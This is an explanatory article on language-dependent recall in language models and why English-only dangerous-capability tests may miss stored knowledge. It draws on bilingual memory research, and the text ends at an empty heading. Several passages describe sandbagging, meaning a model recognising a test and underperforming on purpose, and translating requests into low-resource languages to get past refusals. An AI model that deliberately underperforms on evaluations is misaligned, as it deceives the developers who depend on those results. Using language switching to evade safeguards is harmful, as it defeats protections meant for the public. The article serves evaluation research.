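# Language-dependent recall and hidden capabilities in AI model evaluations

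## What language-dependent recall is and why it matters for testing

Language-dependent recall is retrieval that succeeds when a language model works in one language and fails when it works in another. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from text in many languages at once, but facts they learn from one language are often unavailable in others. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), a Google Research post that introduces a benchmark of such facts, gives the example of the Sarwadharma inscription, an eastern Javanese artefact from the time of King Kertanagara. A model asked about it in Indonesian gives detailed information, including the year it was written, 1269, but cannot give as much detail in Chinese or German. The inscription has an article only on the Indonesian Wikipedia.

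Language-dependent recall matters to people who test models for safety. Before release, developers check whether a model could give serious help with threats such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and these tests are mostly in English. If some of what a model can do comes out only in another language, an English test will miss it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that an assessment in English alone may understate what a model can surface, because some relevant technical knowledge sits in non-English literature and communities. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum gives no estimate of how large the understatement might be.

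### Source, query and thinking language

Up to three languages can be involved when a model answers a question. The source language is the one in which a fact mainly appears in the training data. For the inscription, that is presumably Indonesian, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most models, so Goldman and Shaham use the presence of a Wikipedia article as a stand-in. The query language is the language of the user's question. The thinking language is the language of the intermediate reasoning that many models now write before they answer. For example, a German tourist might type her question in German, the model might reason about it in English, and the date she wants might come from Indonesian text.

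Recall could depend on the query language or on the thinking language. A model that fails on a question in German might succeed if it reasoned in Indonesian and translated only the result. Translating an exam changes the query language but may not change the thinking language. If the model still reasons in English about questions in Indonesian, the exam hasn't tested what it can recall when it reasons in Indonesian.

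### Encoding and recall

Suppose the model cannot give the inscription's date in German. Training may not have encoded the date, meaning stored it in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Or the date may be stored there, but the German question fails to trigger recall, which is producing a stored fact when asked. A wrong answer looks the same in either case.

With the inscription, the Indonesian answer settles the matter, since a model would hardly guess 1269. Most wrong answers come without such a convenient check. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, devised a way to separate the two failures without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they gave the model the original passage up to the point just before the fact, and asked it to complete the sentence or to answer a question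 about it. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions: where did the band Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? The model answered each question $q$ eight times. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

A model encodes a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of the two encoding tasks, since one success under favourable conditions is enough to show that the model has stored the fact. It knows the fact only if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four recall questions, because knowing something should not depend on how one is asked.

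GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, two leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11–12% even with thinking. They failed mostly on obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini-3-Pro encoded almost as many of the facts from the least-viewed pages (94.5%) as from the most-viewed (99.5%), but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall still depends on the conditions under which the model learned a fact.

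Calderon and colleagues did not vary the language, so their conclusion may not apply to a German question about something learned in Indonesian, however far that seems from the conditions of learning. They did vary the phrasing, which made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Some changes to a question therefore matter and others don't, and only experiments that change the language can show whether that change matters. The facts they tested also come from an encyclopedia, and may be a poor guide to how models retrieve the details of a laboratory procedure.

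### What a failed test shows

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks meant to measure what a model can do. It is a dangerous-capability evaluation when the tasks concern serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or similar harms. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failure does not set an upper bound, because somebody else may get further with the same model.

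In one cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws called buffer overflows on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding, which is the software that feeds a model instructions and carries out its actions. The success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends that evaluators begin with basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and judge which of them a little more effort would probably fix. The aim is to estimate what a model could do with moderate elicitation effort, without doing all of that work. A hidden capability is anything a model can do that a given test failed to bring out, whatever the cause. The language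 of the question is one more setting that a tester can get wrong. It is also unusually easy for an attacker to change, since this takes only a second language or a translation program and no engineering.

More testing helps less than one might hope. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat "the model cannot do this" as a statistical hypothesis: after $n$ independent attempts and $k$ successes, may one conclude that the true success rate lies below some threshold $p_0$? With no successes at all, and the usual 5% risk of error, the condition is

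$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05.$$

An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to conclude that a model's success rate is below 1%. Several widely cited findings that a model lacks a capability reportedly rest on too little data to support the policy claims attached to them. If all 299 attempts are in English, the result bounds the success rate only for questions in English. Even ten thousand more English attempts would not bound the rate in Indonesian.

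Repeated attempts can make a model appear to have a hidden ability. A model that answers a question correctly on 5% of English attempts will get it right at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. A tester who gets one correct answer after trying ten languages may therefore be seeing only the effect of making ten attempts. A same-budget control addresses this by giving the model as many attempts in English as it got across all the languages together.

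Some failures are still useful evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes "rule-out" thresholds. If a test is much easier than the real task and the model still does badly, evaluators may reasonably infer that the model lacks the ability. This inference assumes that the test is easy for any model that has the ability, but a test in English may not be easy for a model that can reach the relevant knowledge mainly through Chinese. Even so, failing to rule out an ability is not evidence that the model has it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that, in testing generally, gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

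Developers use evaluation results in decisions about release. They usually compare the results with risk thresholds, and crossing a threshold calls for specific action, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety. Often the action is to add safeguards, which include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

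In a case like that, an ability that English tests missed might change little, because the safeguards are already in place. It would matter a good deal for a model that English tests put just below the threshold. The worst case is a model whose parameters the developer publishes. Its risks spread irreversibly, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, and its safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

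### Ability, willingness and proficiency

A model's score can change with the language for reasons unrelated to recall. The model may be less willing to do a task in one language, even if it is able to, or it may be less proficient in that language, meaning that it understands and writes the language less well whatever the subject.

A model might refuse a question about nerve agents in English but answer it in a language that is rare in its training data. This is a weakness, and the Frontier Model Forum reports emerging evidence that safety training degrades outside English. But it doesn't necessarily reveal a new ability, because the model may have been able to answer in English all along, with the change of language only getting past a safeguard. That problem requires a better safeguard rather than the better test needed to find a missed ability.

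To tell the cases apart, a tester can run the questions on both the public version of the model and a version without safeguards. If the version without safeguards also does better in the second language, a difference in willingness is an unlikely explanation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues, on more general grounds, for publishing both sets of results. The comparison is imperfect. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than those without, possibly because the training that removes refusals also does some damage, and they ask developers to report how far refusals affected a result. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, is a further complication because it targets ability itself. A tester who wants to know what the model could do before unlearning needs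 a copy from before that step.

Proficiency tends to have the opposite effect. Most leading models handle English at least as well as any other language, so switching away from English usually makes every question somewhat harder. The remaining difference comes from knowledge access, which is how easily a model reaches a given fact through a given language. Proficiency and knowledge access can differ widely. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's post, reports that a model succeeded on 94% of examples when given the relevant passage in its source language and a question in another, against about 35% from memory. The model could evidently understand the questions, so its main difficulty was accessing the facts.

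Average scores are a poor guide to whether testing in a second language reveals more of what a model can do. On the same exam, switching languages can give the model access to some knowledge while making it less proficient. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of a hundred questions in English and 50 in Indonesian. If ten of those 50 are questions it failed in English, it can answer 70 in total, and the English exam has missed a seventh of what it can do despite the higher score.

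### Hidden by accident or withheld on purpose

Nothing about the inscription suggests that the model is keeping the date from German speakers. Concealment is a worry about a different phenomenon, sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. Barnett and Thiergart worry about a deliberate form, in which a system recognises that it is being tested for hacking skill and underperforms, leading its developers to install weaker security than they need. Language-dependent recall requires no intent, only that training tied a fact more closely to the words of one language than to those of another.

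Testing a model in other languages is a sensible way to look for abilities that are hidden by accident. It is less reliable when the model is failing on purpose, because the model can do the same on a translated test.

Deliberate underperformance can produce the same gap between languages as language-dependent recall. Dangerous-capability tests are mostly in English, so a model might conceivably come to treat an English exam question as a sign that it is being tested, and underperform only on such questions. Evaluators can check for this by also testing harmless facts. A model has no evident reason to hide the date of a Javanese inscription, so if the gap is as large for harmless facts as for dangerous ones, an accidental failure of recall is the simpler explanation.

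## Three views of what English-only testing misses

Researchers have written much about how models behave in different languages, but less about what this means for tests of dangerous capabilities. Their work supports three views of what an English-only test misses. It might miss real ability. It might miss very little, because models perform best in English. Or it might mainly miss weak safeguards. A full argument for any of these views draws on several works, most of which were written for other purposes.

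### English tests understate ability

The case for thinking that English tests understate ability goes like this:

1. Models learn from text in many languages, and some of what they learn appears mainly in one of them.
2. A model often fails to recall in one language what it learned mainly from another.
3. No single language reaches everything that a model has stored.
4. Some knowledge that would help with weapons or cyberattacks appears mainly outside English.
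5. So a capability test in English alone understates what the model can do.

Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) coined the term *Language Specific Knowledge*, the title of their paper, for the possibility that a model knows more about a topic in one language than in another. They suggest that more is written about a culture in its own language than in others, so some knowledge may end up available only in certain "expert" languages.

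*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) argues most directly that no single language is enough. It compares several ways of having a model use another language before answering. Telling the model always to reason in English helped, but having it first consider where the fact probably came from and then choose a language helped more. The paper concludes that a single intermediate language "cannot act as a universal key to all latent knowledge".

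Diskind and colleagues studied encyclopedic facts and did not discuss weapons. Premise 4 comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which gave only a tentative warning. The argument is therefore better supported for ordinary facts than for the dangerous ones that matter most to testers.

*MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, reports that models generally did better when questions stayed in the local language than when they were translated into English, with Hindi as an exception. Models usually perform much better in English, so something other than proficiency must be helping in the local language. *MultiLoKo* also cautions that when comparing models without seeing their training data, one cannot tell whether a model that does well in English transferred the knowledge from another language or was trained on more English text about the subject.

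The argument holds even if the model can sometimes recall a fact in English. Suppose a model recalls some detail in one of every thousand attempts in English, but in half its attempts in Russian. An English test of ordinary length will almost certainly miss the detail. A very long one would find it, but few testers would have a reason to keep going.

### English is close to the ceiling

On the opposite view, a model's performance in English is close to the best it can manage in any language:

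1. Models understand and write English better than other languages.
2. They do most of their thinking in English, whatever language the user writes in.
3. Languages share concepts inside the model, so what it learns in one language is available in the others.
4. An English question can therefore draw on everything the model knows, with the least loss of proficiency.
5. So a test in English comes close to the model's best performance, and translating the test would mostly lower the score.

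Developers more often imply this view by how they test than argue for it. A developer who tests only in English, and treats the result as a measure of what the model can do, acts as though the view were true. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, implies something similar. It gives scores on Global-MMLU, a translated version of a widely used exam, as percentages of the same model's English score, so English is always 100%. Anthropic does not claim there that English is a ceiling. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) classifies the exam's content as centred on the United States, so the exam gives other languages little chance to show an advantage and would be a poor test of whether English is a ceiling.

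Several researchers have provided evidence for individual premises without drawing the conclusion. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models that write out their reasoning mostly did so in English or Chinese, regardless of the language of the question. Making them reason in the user's language generally lowered their scores in mathematics and academic subjects. But the paper also reports that reasoning in the user's language can help with questions about culture.

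Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked inside four open models and concluded that the models make key decisions in a form closest to English, even when the input and output are in another language. They also found that different languages share representations of facts. They were worried about fairness to people who use other languages, and did not ask whether English-only tests miss anything.

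Anthropic has published similar evidence about Claude. When its researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal features (patterns of activity associated with a concept) became active each time. Larger models shared more features across languages. Anthropic says this suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another.

Models can share knowledge across languages, but they may not always do so. Smallness comes up constantly in every language. Schut and colleagues tested capital cities, and a model has probably read that Ottawa is the capital of Canada in every major language it knows. It may share a fact like that across languages without sharing one it read only in Indonesian. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the space in which models encode knowledge as partly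 unified across languages but different between language families, which is compatible with the Indonesian fact being shared or not.

An English question may not work as well as one in another language, even for a model that usually works in English. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models mostly replied in English to questions in Chinese and Korean, yet answered them better than English translations of the same questions. The original wording seems to have helped the models recall the answers.

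Models are not always most proficient in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) cites a study of 26 languages in which models were generally better at finding information in long texts in Polish, Russian and the Romance languages than in English.

Still, English has a good claim to be the best single language for a test, especially when the alternative is a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training. A model's knowledge of a country evidently doesn't have to come through that country's own language. *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that questions about Nigeria produced the worst results when asked in Yorùbá. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that models often did better on questions about China, India and Japan than on questions about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly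 in Chinese and Hindi.

### Safeguards change more than ability

A third group of researchers has studied what models refuse to do in different languages. Their work suggests another argument:

1. Developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other widely used languages.
2. The refusals that a model learns in this way carry over only partly to other languages.
3. Its abilities carry over better, so it can still help with a request that it ought to have refused.
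4. An attacker who changes language therefore gains mostly help that the model could already have given in English.
5. So the main thing that English-only testing misses is weak refusals, and hidden ability matters less.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models the same malicious requests in different languages. The models responded unsafely much more often in lower-resource languages. The Frontier Model Forum lists translation into such languages among the known ways to get past a model's refusals. As with the question about nerve agents, getting past a refusal doesn't necessarily reveal a new ability.

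Neither Shen and colleagues nor the Forum compares the size of this problem with that of hidden ability, and the Forum warns about both. The claim that safeguards matter *more* is therefore an inference, and it depends heavily on premise 3. Refusals may be weakest in the languages the model understands worst. If the model's advice is bad in fluent English, it won't be much better in broken Swahili, so an attacker who gets past the refusal might gain very little.

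An attacker might be able to get around this difficulty. Tam and colleagues found that models consistently reasoned in English when asked questions in Swahili or Telugu. If a safeguard responds mainly to the language of the question while the model reasons in English, an attacker could get the weaker refusal without losing much of the model's skill. This is uncertain because the way the reasoning language affected safety varied between languages in their tests.

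Safeguards are not always weaker outside English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that about a third of the model configurations they tested, mostly from the Grok and DeepSeek families, were least safe in English. An English test would catch the worst behaviour of those models but reveal little about how the rest behave in Javanese.

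The Forum says it is unclear whether safety degrades in other languages because of the model, the filters developers place around it, or both. If only the filters fail, testing the model without them will show no difference between languages, and the developer needs a filter that works in more languages.

### How far the views are compatible

A model can perform best in English and still fail to show some of what it knows when tested in English. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure these two effects separately. They gave models multiple-choice questions in English and in a local language. Only some of the questions required knowledge of the local culture. From the answers, they estimated each model's ability, $\theta$, on each kind of question in each language, adjusting for question difficulty.

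On questions that require no local knowledge, the difference between languages should reflect proficiency alone:

$$G = \theta_{\text{general, local}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}}.$$

On questions about the local culture, the difference reflects both proficiency and knowledge access:

$$L = \theta_{\text{cultural, local}} - \theta_{\text{cultural, English}}.$$

Subtracting $G$ from $L$ gives an estimate of knowledge access, $K = L - G$. The difference that a tester sees on cultural questions, $L$, is therefore the sum of a proficiency effect, $G$, and an access effect, $K$.

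Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that $G$ was almost always negative, meaning models were more proficient in English, while $K$ was almost always positive, meaning the local language gave better access to local knowledge. Models did better overall in English when the loss of proficiency was larger than the gain in access. In those cases, a tester who looked only at the total would have missed the local language's advantage.

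Translation may exaggerate that advantage. The general questions came from an exam translated from English, whereas the cultural questions were written in the local language and the researchers translated them into English. If translation makes any question harder by an amount $t$, it lowers $G$ by $t$ and raises $L$ by $t$, so $K$ comes out $2t$ too high and would be positive even if the local language gave no better access. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions and removed poor ones, which should reduce $t$ but may not eliminate it. Romanou and colleagues also compared native questions with English translations, and they mention translation quality as a possible explanation for their results.

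Safeguards could be weaker in other languages whether or not English tests miss some of a model's ability. If English tests show nearly all of that ability, switching languages would mainly affect refusals. If they miss some of it, switching could give an attacker both a weaker refusal and better access to what the model knows. The three views disagree about how much each effect matters, and therefore about where developers should spend their effort. Someone worried about hidden ability would run capability tests in more languages. Someone who thinks English tests already show nearly all of the ability would work on better elicitation in English, and someone worried mainly about safeguards would test refusals in more languages.

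### The questions that divide them

Four questions would do most to settle the disagreement.

1. **Has the model stored the fact?** If it hasn't, no language will help and the English test has missed nothing. Romanou and colleagues call a fact "knowledge-dark" if the models they tested, taken together, did no better than chance on it in either English or the original language. They think that such facts are most plausibly absent from the models. That may be too quick, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded.

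2. **Does changing the language do more than extra attempts would?** Diskind and colleagues compared attempts through thirteen languages with thirteen attempts in the language of the question, and the mixture of languages did better. But the advantage was much smaller for questions in English than for questions in Japanese. The English comparison is the relevant one here, because it shows what a tester who already works in English would gain. If a same-budget control in English removed the advantage altogether, testers could reasonably go on using English, even if the model had learned many of its facts from other languages.

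3. **Does the effect reach skills?** Planning an experiment or finding a flaw in software takes reasoning as well as facts, and Tam and colleagues' results suggest that English is usually a good language for reasoning. Diskind and colleagues did not test complex problem-solving. Agarwal and colleagues did ask whether models might reason better in another language, but they used questions about cultural and social norms. Skills and facts are also hard to separate in practice. A model might plan a procedure best in English and still get stuck on one detail that it could recall only in Chinese.

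4. **Does it reach dangerous domains?** Most of the evidence for hidden knowledge concerns culture, local history and regional exams. Scientists publish much of their work in English, so a model may have read most of the relevant science in English too. On the other hand, a technical manual that exists only in Russian would be just the kind of source that the Forum has in mind. Evidence about safeguards comes closer to the dangerous domains, since the requests that Zhang, Patel and colleagues used include some about weapons. But they graded whether the responses were safe, which is different from whether they would work. A model that cheerfully gives useless instructions for a weapon in Bengali has failed the safety test without showing any dangerous ability.

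## What studies of bilingual memory found and how far models resemble people

Bilingual people often find a memory easier to recall in the language in which they formed it, an effect psychologists call language-dependent memory. The review *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism* (Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a co-author who grew up in Moldova speaking Romanian and moved to the United States at 17. This co-author can easily recall a childhood phone number when asked in Romanian but struggles to report the digits in English.

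This sounds a lot like the model that gives the date of a Javanese inscription when asked in Indonesian but not when asked in German. Researchers who study models have noticed the similarity, and they took the terms "encoding" and "recall" from the psychology of memory. But most experiments on bilingual people measured something rather different from what capability tests measure.

### Encoding specificity

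Memory holds far more than a person can retrieve at any one moment. Koriat (2000) explains this with two terms that Tulving and Pearlstone introduced in 1966. Information is *available* if it is in memory and *accessible* if the person can currently retrieve it. This distinction corresponds to the difference between what a model encodes and what it can recall.

Whether people can recall something often depends on the cue they are given. In 1973 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the principle of encoding specificity, under which a cue helps to the extent that it matches how the person stored the memory. Lancaster University's *Encoding specificity* gives the example of someone who memorises the word "tree" as part of "apple tree" and then has more trouble recognising it in "family tree". A person's surroundings and state of mind can also be part of the match. Scuba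 divers who learned lists of words underwater remembered them better underwater, and people who learned something while drunk remember it more easily when drunk again. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think language can be part of both a person's surroundings and their state of mind.

The principle predicts an advantage for matching languages, which is different from an advantage for one language over another. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs material from both languages and questions in both. Let $R_{sq}$ be the amount that people recall when the material comes from language $s$ and the question is in language $q$. For languages A and B, the average advantage of a match is

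$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(R_{AA} - R_{AB}) + (R_{BB} - R_{BA})\right].$$

If people do better whenever they speak A, the first difference goes up and the second goes down by the same amount, so $M$ doesn't change. Someone who asks only about Indonesian facts, in Indonesian and in English, measures only one of the two differences and can't separate the effect of the match from general proficiency.

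### What immigrants remember in each language

*Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories* (Marian and Neisser, 2000) tested whether language acts as a cue to people's memories of their own lives. Russian–English bilinguals recalled more from the Russian-speaking period of their lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from the English-speaking period when interviewed in English. An earlier conference paper, *Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999), details two experiments with the same design.

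The first involved twenty students at Cornell University, who had immigrated at the age of 14 on average and were now about 22. Each student was interviewed once in Russian and once in English. Each time, the interviewer gave eight prompts, such as "summer", "doctor" or "getting lost", and the student described the first event from their own life that came to mind. Marian told the students she was comparing storytelling in different languages, and none of them guessed the study was about memory. Afterwards, they said which language they had been speaking or hearing at the time of each event.

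People recalled an average of 5.15 memories from Russian-speaking times in the Russian interviews and 2.85 in the English interviews. From English-speaking times, they recalled an average of 1.3 in the Russian interviews and 3.35 in the English ones. Events at which they had spoken both languages came up about equally often in either interview. These figures give an $M$ of about 2.2 memories per eight prompts, so the language of the interview affected roughly a quarter of the answers. This is a large effect, but the group studied was small.

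Interviews in Russian and English differ in at least two ways, the language of the conversation and the language of the word that prompts each memory. Marian's second experiment, with 24 students, varied these separately. During a Russian interview, for example, the interviewer gave half the prompts in English, but both people otherwise spoke Russian. Each of the four combinations produced 96 memories. The table shows how many came from English-speaking periods of the students' lives.

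| | Russian prompt word | English prompt word |
|---|---|---|
| **Russian conversation** | 10 | 17 |
| **English conversation** | 27 | 37 |

The language of the conversation and the language of the prompt word both affected recall, and their effects were roughly additive. The conversation had a stronger effect than the prompt word on English memories. The difference was in the same direction for Russian memories but was not statistically significant.

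Even when the conversation and the prompt were both in English, only 37 of the 96 memories came from English-speaking times, while 48 came from Russian-speaking ones. Language affected how likely people were to recall a given kind of memory, but they still recalled many memories from times when they spoke the other language.

A bigger problem with treating these results as a guide to hidden knowledge is that the students had to describe whichever memory came first. Somebody who describes a birthday in Moscow when asked in Russian, and one in Ithaca when asked in English, may be able to remember both. The experiments show that language affects which memory comes to mind, but not that people were unable to recall a particular memory in the other language, which is the kind of inability that matters for a capability test.

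Other researchers have since replicated the basic finding. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list studies of Polish–Danish, Spanish–English, Japanese–English and Danish–English bilinguals. Kanaya, Pezdek and Marsh (2015), in *The language dependent recall effect influences the number of items recalled*, studied how much people remember as well as which events. They randomly assigned 39 Spanish–English bilinguals to write about one childhood memory and one recent memory in either Spanish or English, and report that language-dependent recall affected the number of items recalled.

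A 1998 experiment by Schrauf and Rubin, described in their 2000 paper *Internal languages of retrieval*, did not find the effect. It involved twelve Spanish speakers in their sixties who had moved to the United States as adults. They responded to fifty words in Spanish on one day and fifty in English on another. The Spanish words did not bring back earlier memories than the English ones did. Marian, discussing a previous report of this result, suggested that age at the time of an event was too crude a measure. These immigrants had used both languages for decades, so a memory from the age of 45 could belong to either.

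Eight of the twelve participants returned for two more sessions, one in Spanish and one in English, with 16 prompts in each. As soon as they had noted down a memory, they said whether it had come to them in Spanish, in English, in both or in no language. Schrauf and Rubin explained the question by comparing it with dreaming, since bilingual people often say that they dreamed in one language or the other.

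About a fifth of the memories came without words, and about a quarter came in the language not being used in the session. Memories that came in Spanish during English sessions dated from the age of 27 on average, and those that came in English during Spanish sessions dated from the age of 53. The participants had immigrated at 28 on average. Across all memories, though, the language of the session made almost no difference to the average age they dated from, which was about 35 in Spanish sessions and 37 in English sessions.

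Schrauf and Rubin conclude that some memories come "in words", in the language the person was using at the time of the event. The memories with words were no more vivid or emotional than the others. This evidence rests on eight people's reports of what remembering felt like. For example, a woman who remembers her mother's kitchen in Havana might say the memory came in Spanish partly because she knows that everyone there spoke Spanish.

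The language of the session corresponds to a model's query language, and the language in which a person remembers something is something like the model's thinking language. A person can hear a question in English, remember the answer in Spanish and reply in English.

### Schoolwork and general knowledge

Capability tests seldom cover personal memories such as birthdays, so studies of learned material are a closer comparison. In these studies, the experimenter can also choose the language in which people learn something, which separates the language from childhood, home and country.

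In one such experiment, which Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe, Marian and Fausey had English–Spanish bilinguals learn material about biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one of their languages. Participants gave more correct answers when they were tested in the same language, but only if they were similarly proficient in both. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suspect that for participants with a clearly weaker language, the extra effort of working in it made the language itself less noticeable as a cue.

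Later studies fit this pattern. Students highly proficient in both Turkish and English remembered fictional stories better when they read and recalled them in the same language. When someone's second language is poor, however, taking a test in it hurts performance more than the language match helps. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found much the same trade-off in models. The local language gave models better access to local knowledge, but this often didn't make up for their lower proficiency in it.

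The effect extends to mathematics. Bilingual students who learned to solve a type of problem in one language were slower and made more mistakes when tested in the other. Some of this difference may come from recalling facts. Another member of Fernandez-Duque's group, who learned the times tables at an Argentine school, still knows them in Spanish but cannot produce them in English.

Language can also affect what people store in memory. English speakers usually put the manner of a movement into the verb ("Claudia leaped onto the court"), while Spanish speakers tend to say that she entered the court, perhaps adding that she was jumping. In a study that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues review, Spanish speakers had worse recognition memory for the manner of such movements. A person who never stored how Claudia moved won't remember it when asked in another language.

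Marian and Kaushanskaya's experiment on general knowledge, which Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also review, is probably the most useful comparison for AI evaluation. Twenty native Mandarin speakers who had lived in an English-speaking country answered questions in both languages. When asked to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance, they were more likely to say the Statue of Liberty in English and the statue of Mao in Mandarin.

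The effect was much larger when a question had more than one right answer. When people had to name four lakes or four famous actors, answers they had learned in Mandarin made up 76% of responses in Mandarin and 45% in English. When there was only one right answer, such as the capital of Illinois, matching the languages made no significant difference to accuracy, although there were signs that it made people faster. The effect size $\eta^2$, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for, was 0.80 for questions with many answers, 0.66 for those with two and 0.04 for those with one.

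Most questions in factual benchmarks have one right answer, as does the question about the date of the Javanese inscription. Language made the least difference to people's accuracy on questions of this kind, though the experiment included only sixteen of them and might have missed a modest effect. Even so, the research on bilingual people gives less reason to expect models to fail on single facts in the wrong language than the general term "language-dependent memory" suggests.

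### Failed recall in models

Models have trouble retrieving single facts even when the language does not change. Calderon and colleagues tested thirteen models, separating failures to encode a fact from failures to recall it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But recall failures became more common, reaching 40% of all facts without thinking and 33% with it, so the larger models in that family had more stored knowledge that a test could miss.

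Thinking allowed models designed to reason before they answer to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This seems odd at first, because there is nothing to work out in recalling a fact such as where Oasis played its first gig.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps models answer correctly. They prefer the explanation that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. In support of this, thinking recovered at most a fifth of the facts that the model had shown no sign of encoding. Thinking might instead make answers more varied, giving the model more chances to reach the right one, but the models became more consistent when they were thinking. The models might also have inferred the answer from other facts, though this seems unnecessary for questions this simple.

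One study compares a model's failure to recall a fact it has encoded to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person is sure they know something and can often retrieve it by thinking about related things. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, none of the thirteen models did worse when the question was reversed, which the study likens to the way people recognise names they can't produce. A multiple-choice exam can therefore hide a recall failure that an open question would reveal.

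Hearing the first sound of a word often helps people retrieve the rest. In October 2026, Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested a similar cue on models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Models write in tokens, which are pieces of text ranging from a single character to a whole word. The researchers started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their main results exclude answers that were only one token long, because the cue would have been the whole answer.

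On three English benchmarks, the single token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random token lowered accuracy. In further checks on one family of models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening to an answer made no difference.

A model given the first token of an answer can sometimes guess the rest without having stored the fact. If it is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and is given a "P", for example, it can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues tested whether this explained the effect by swapping first tokens between questions. They took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates, and paired those with the same type of answer, so that the right token for one was a wrong token for the other. They also made sure that the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability.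 If the token only helped the model guess, the model should have continued with equal confidence after either. The four models tested were more confident after the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This suggests that the models had often stored something about the right answer, but not every corrected answer was necessarily a case of failed recall. The wrong token also changed the models' answers most of the time, which shows that they readily followed hints. Letting the models reason without a cue provides better evidence. Given sixteen attempts, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 62% of the missed questions that the first token had helped it get right, compared with 47% of all the questions it had missed. So it could reach many of those answers without the cue, though not reliably.

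Sok and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven languages, and the cue improved every model's accuracy in all of them. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, gained 20 percentage points in English, 22 in Spanish, 19 in Japanese, 15 in Arabic and 9 in Russian. These gains don't measure how much knowledge the model stores but fails to recall in each language, because the strength of the cue, the answer's first token, varies by language. In Russian it is often a single Cyrillic letter, whereas one Chinese or Korean character narrows down the possible answers much more.

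Sok and colleagues also did not sort the questions by source language. The model may have failed on a Japanese question because it had learned the fact from English text, or for a reason unrelated to language. The large gains in English show that English tests can miss stored knowledge simply because models are bad at starting an answer. More attempts in English may therefore uncover some of what a change of language seems to uncover, as expected if English is close to the ceiling.

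The first-token cue has a serious drawback as a way of eliciting knowledge, because the tester has to know the answer. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose among the results by its own scoring, it gained little, because it usually scored its own wrong start highest. If changing the language works as a cue at all, a tester or an attacker can use it without knowing the answer.

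### How far the comparison goes

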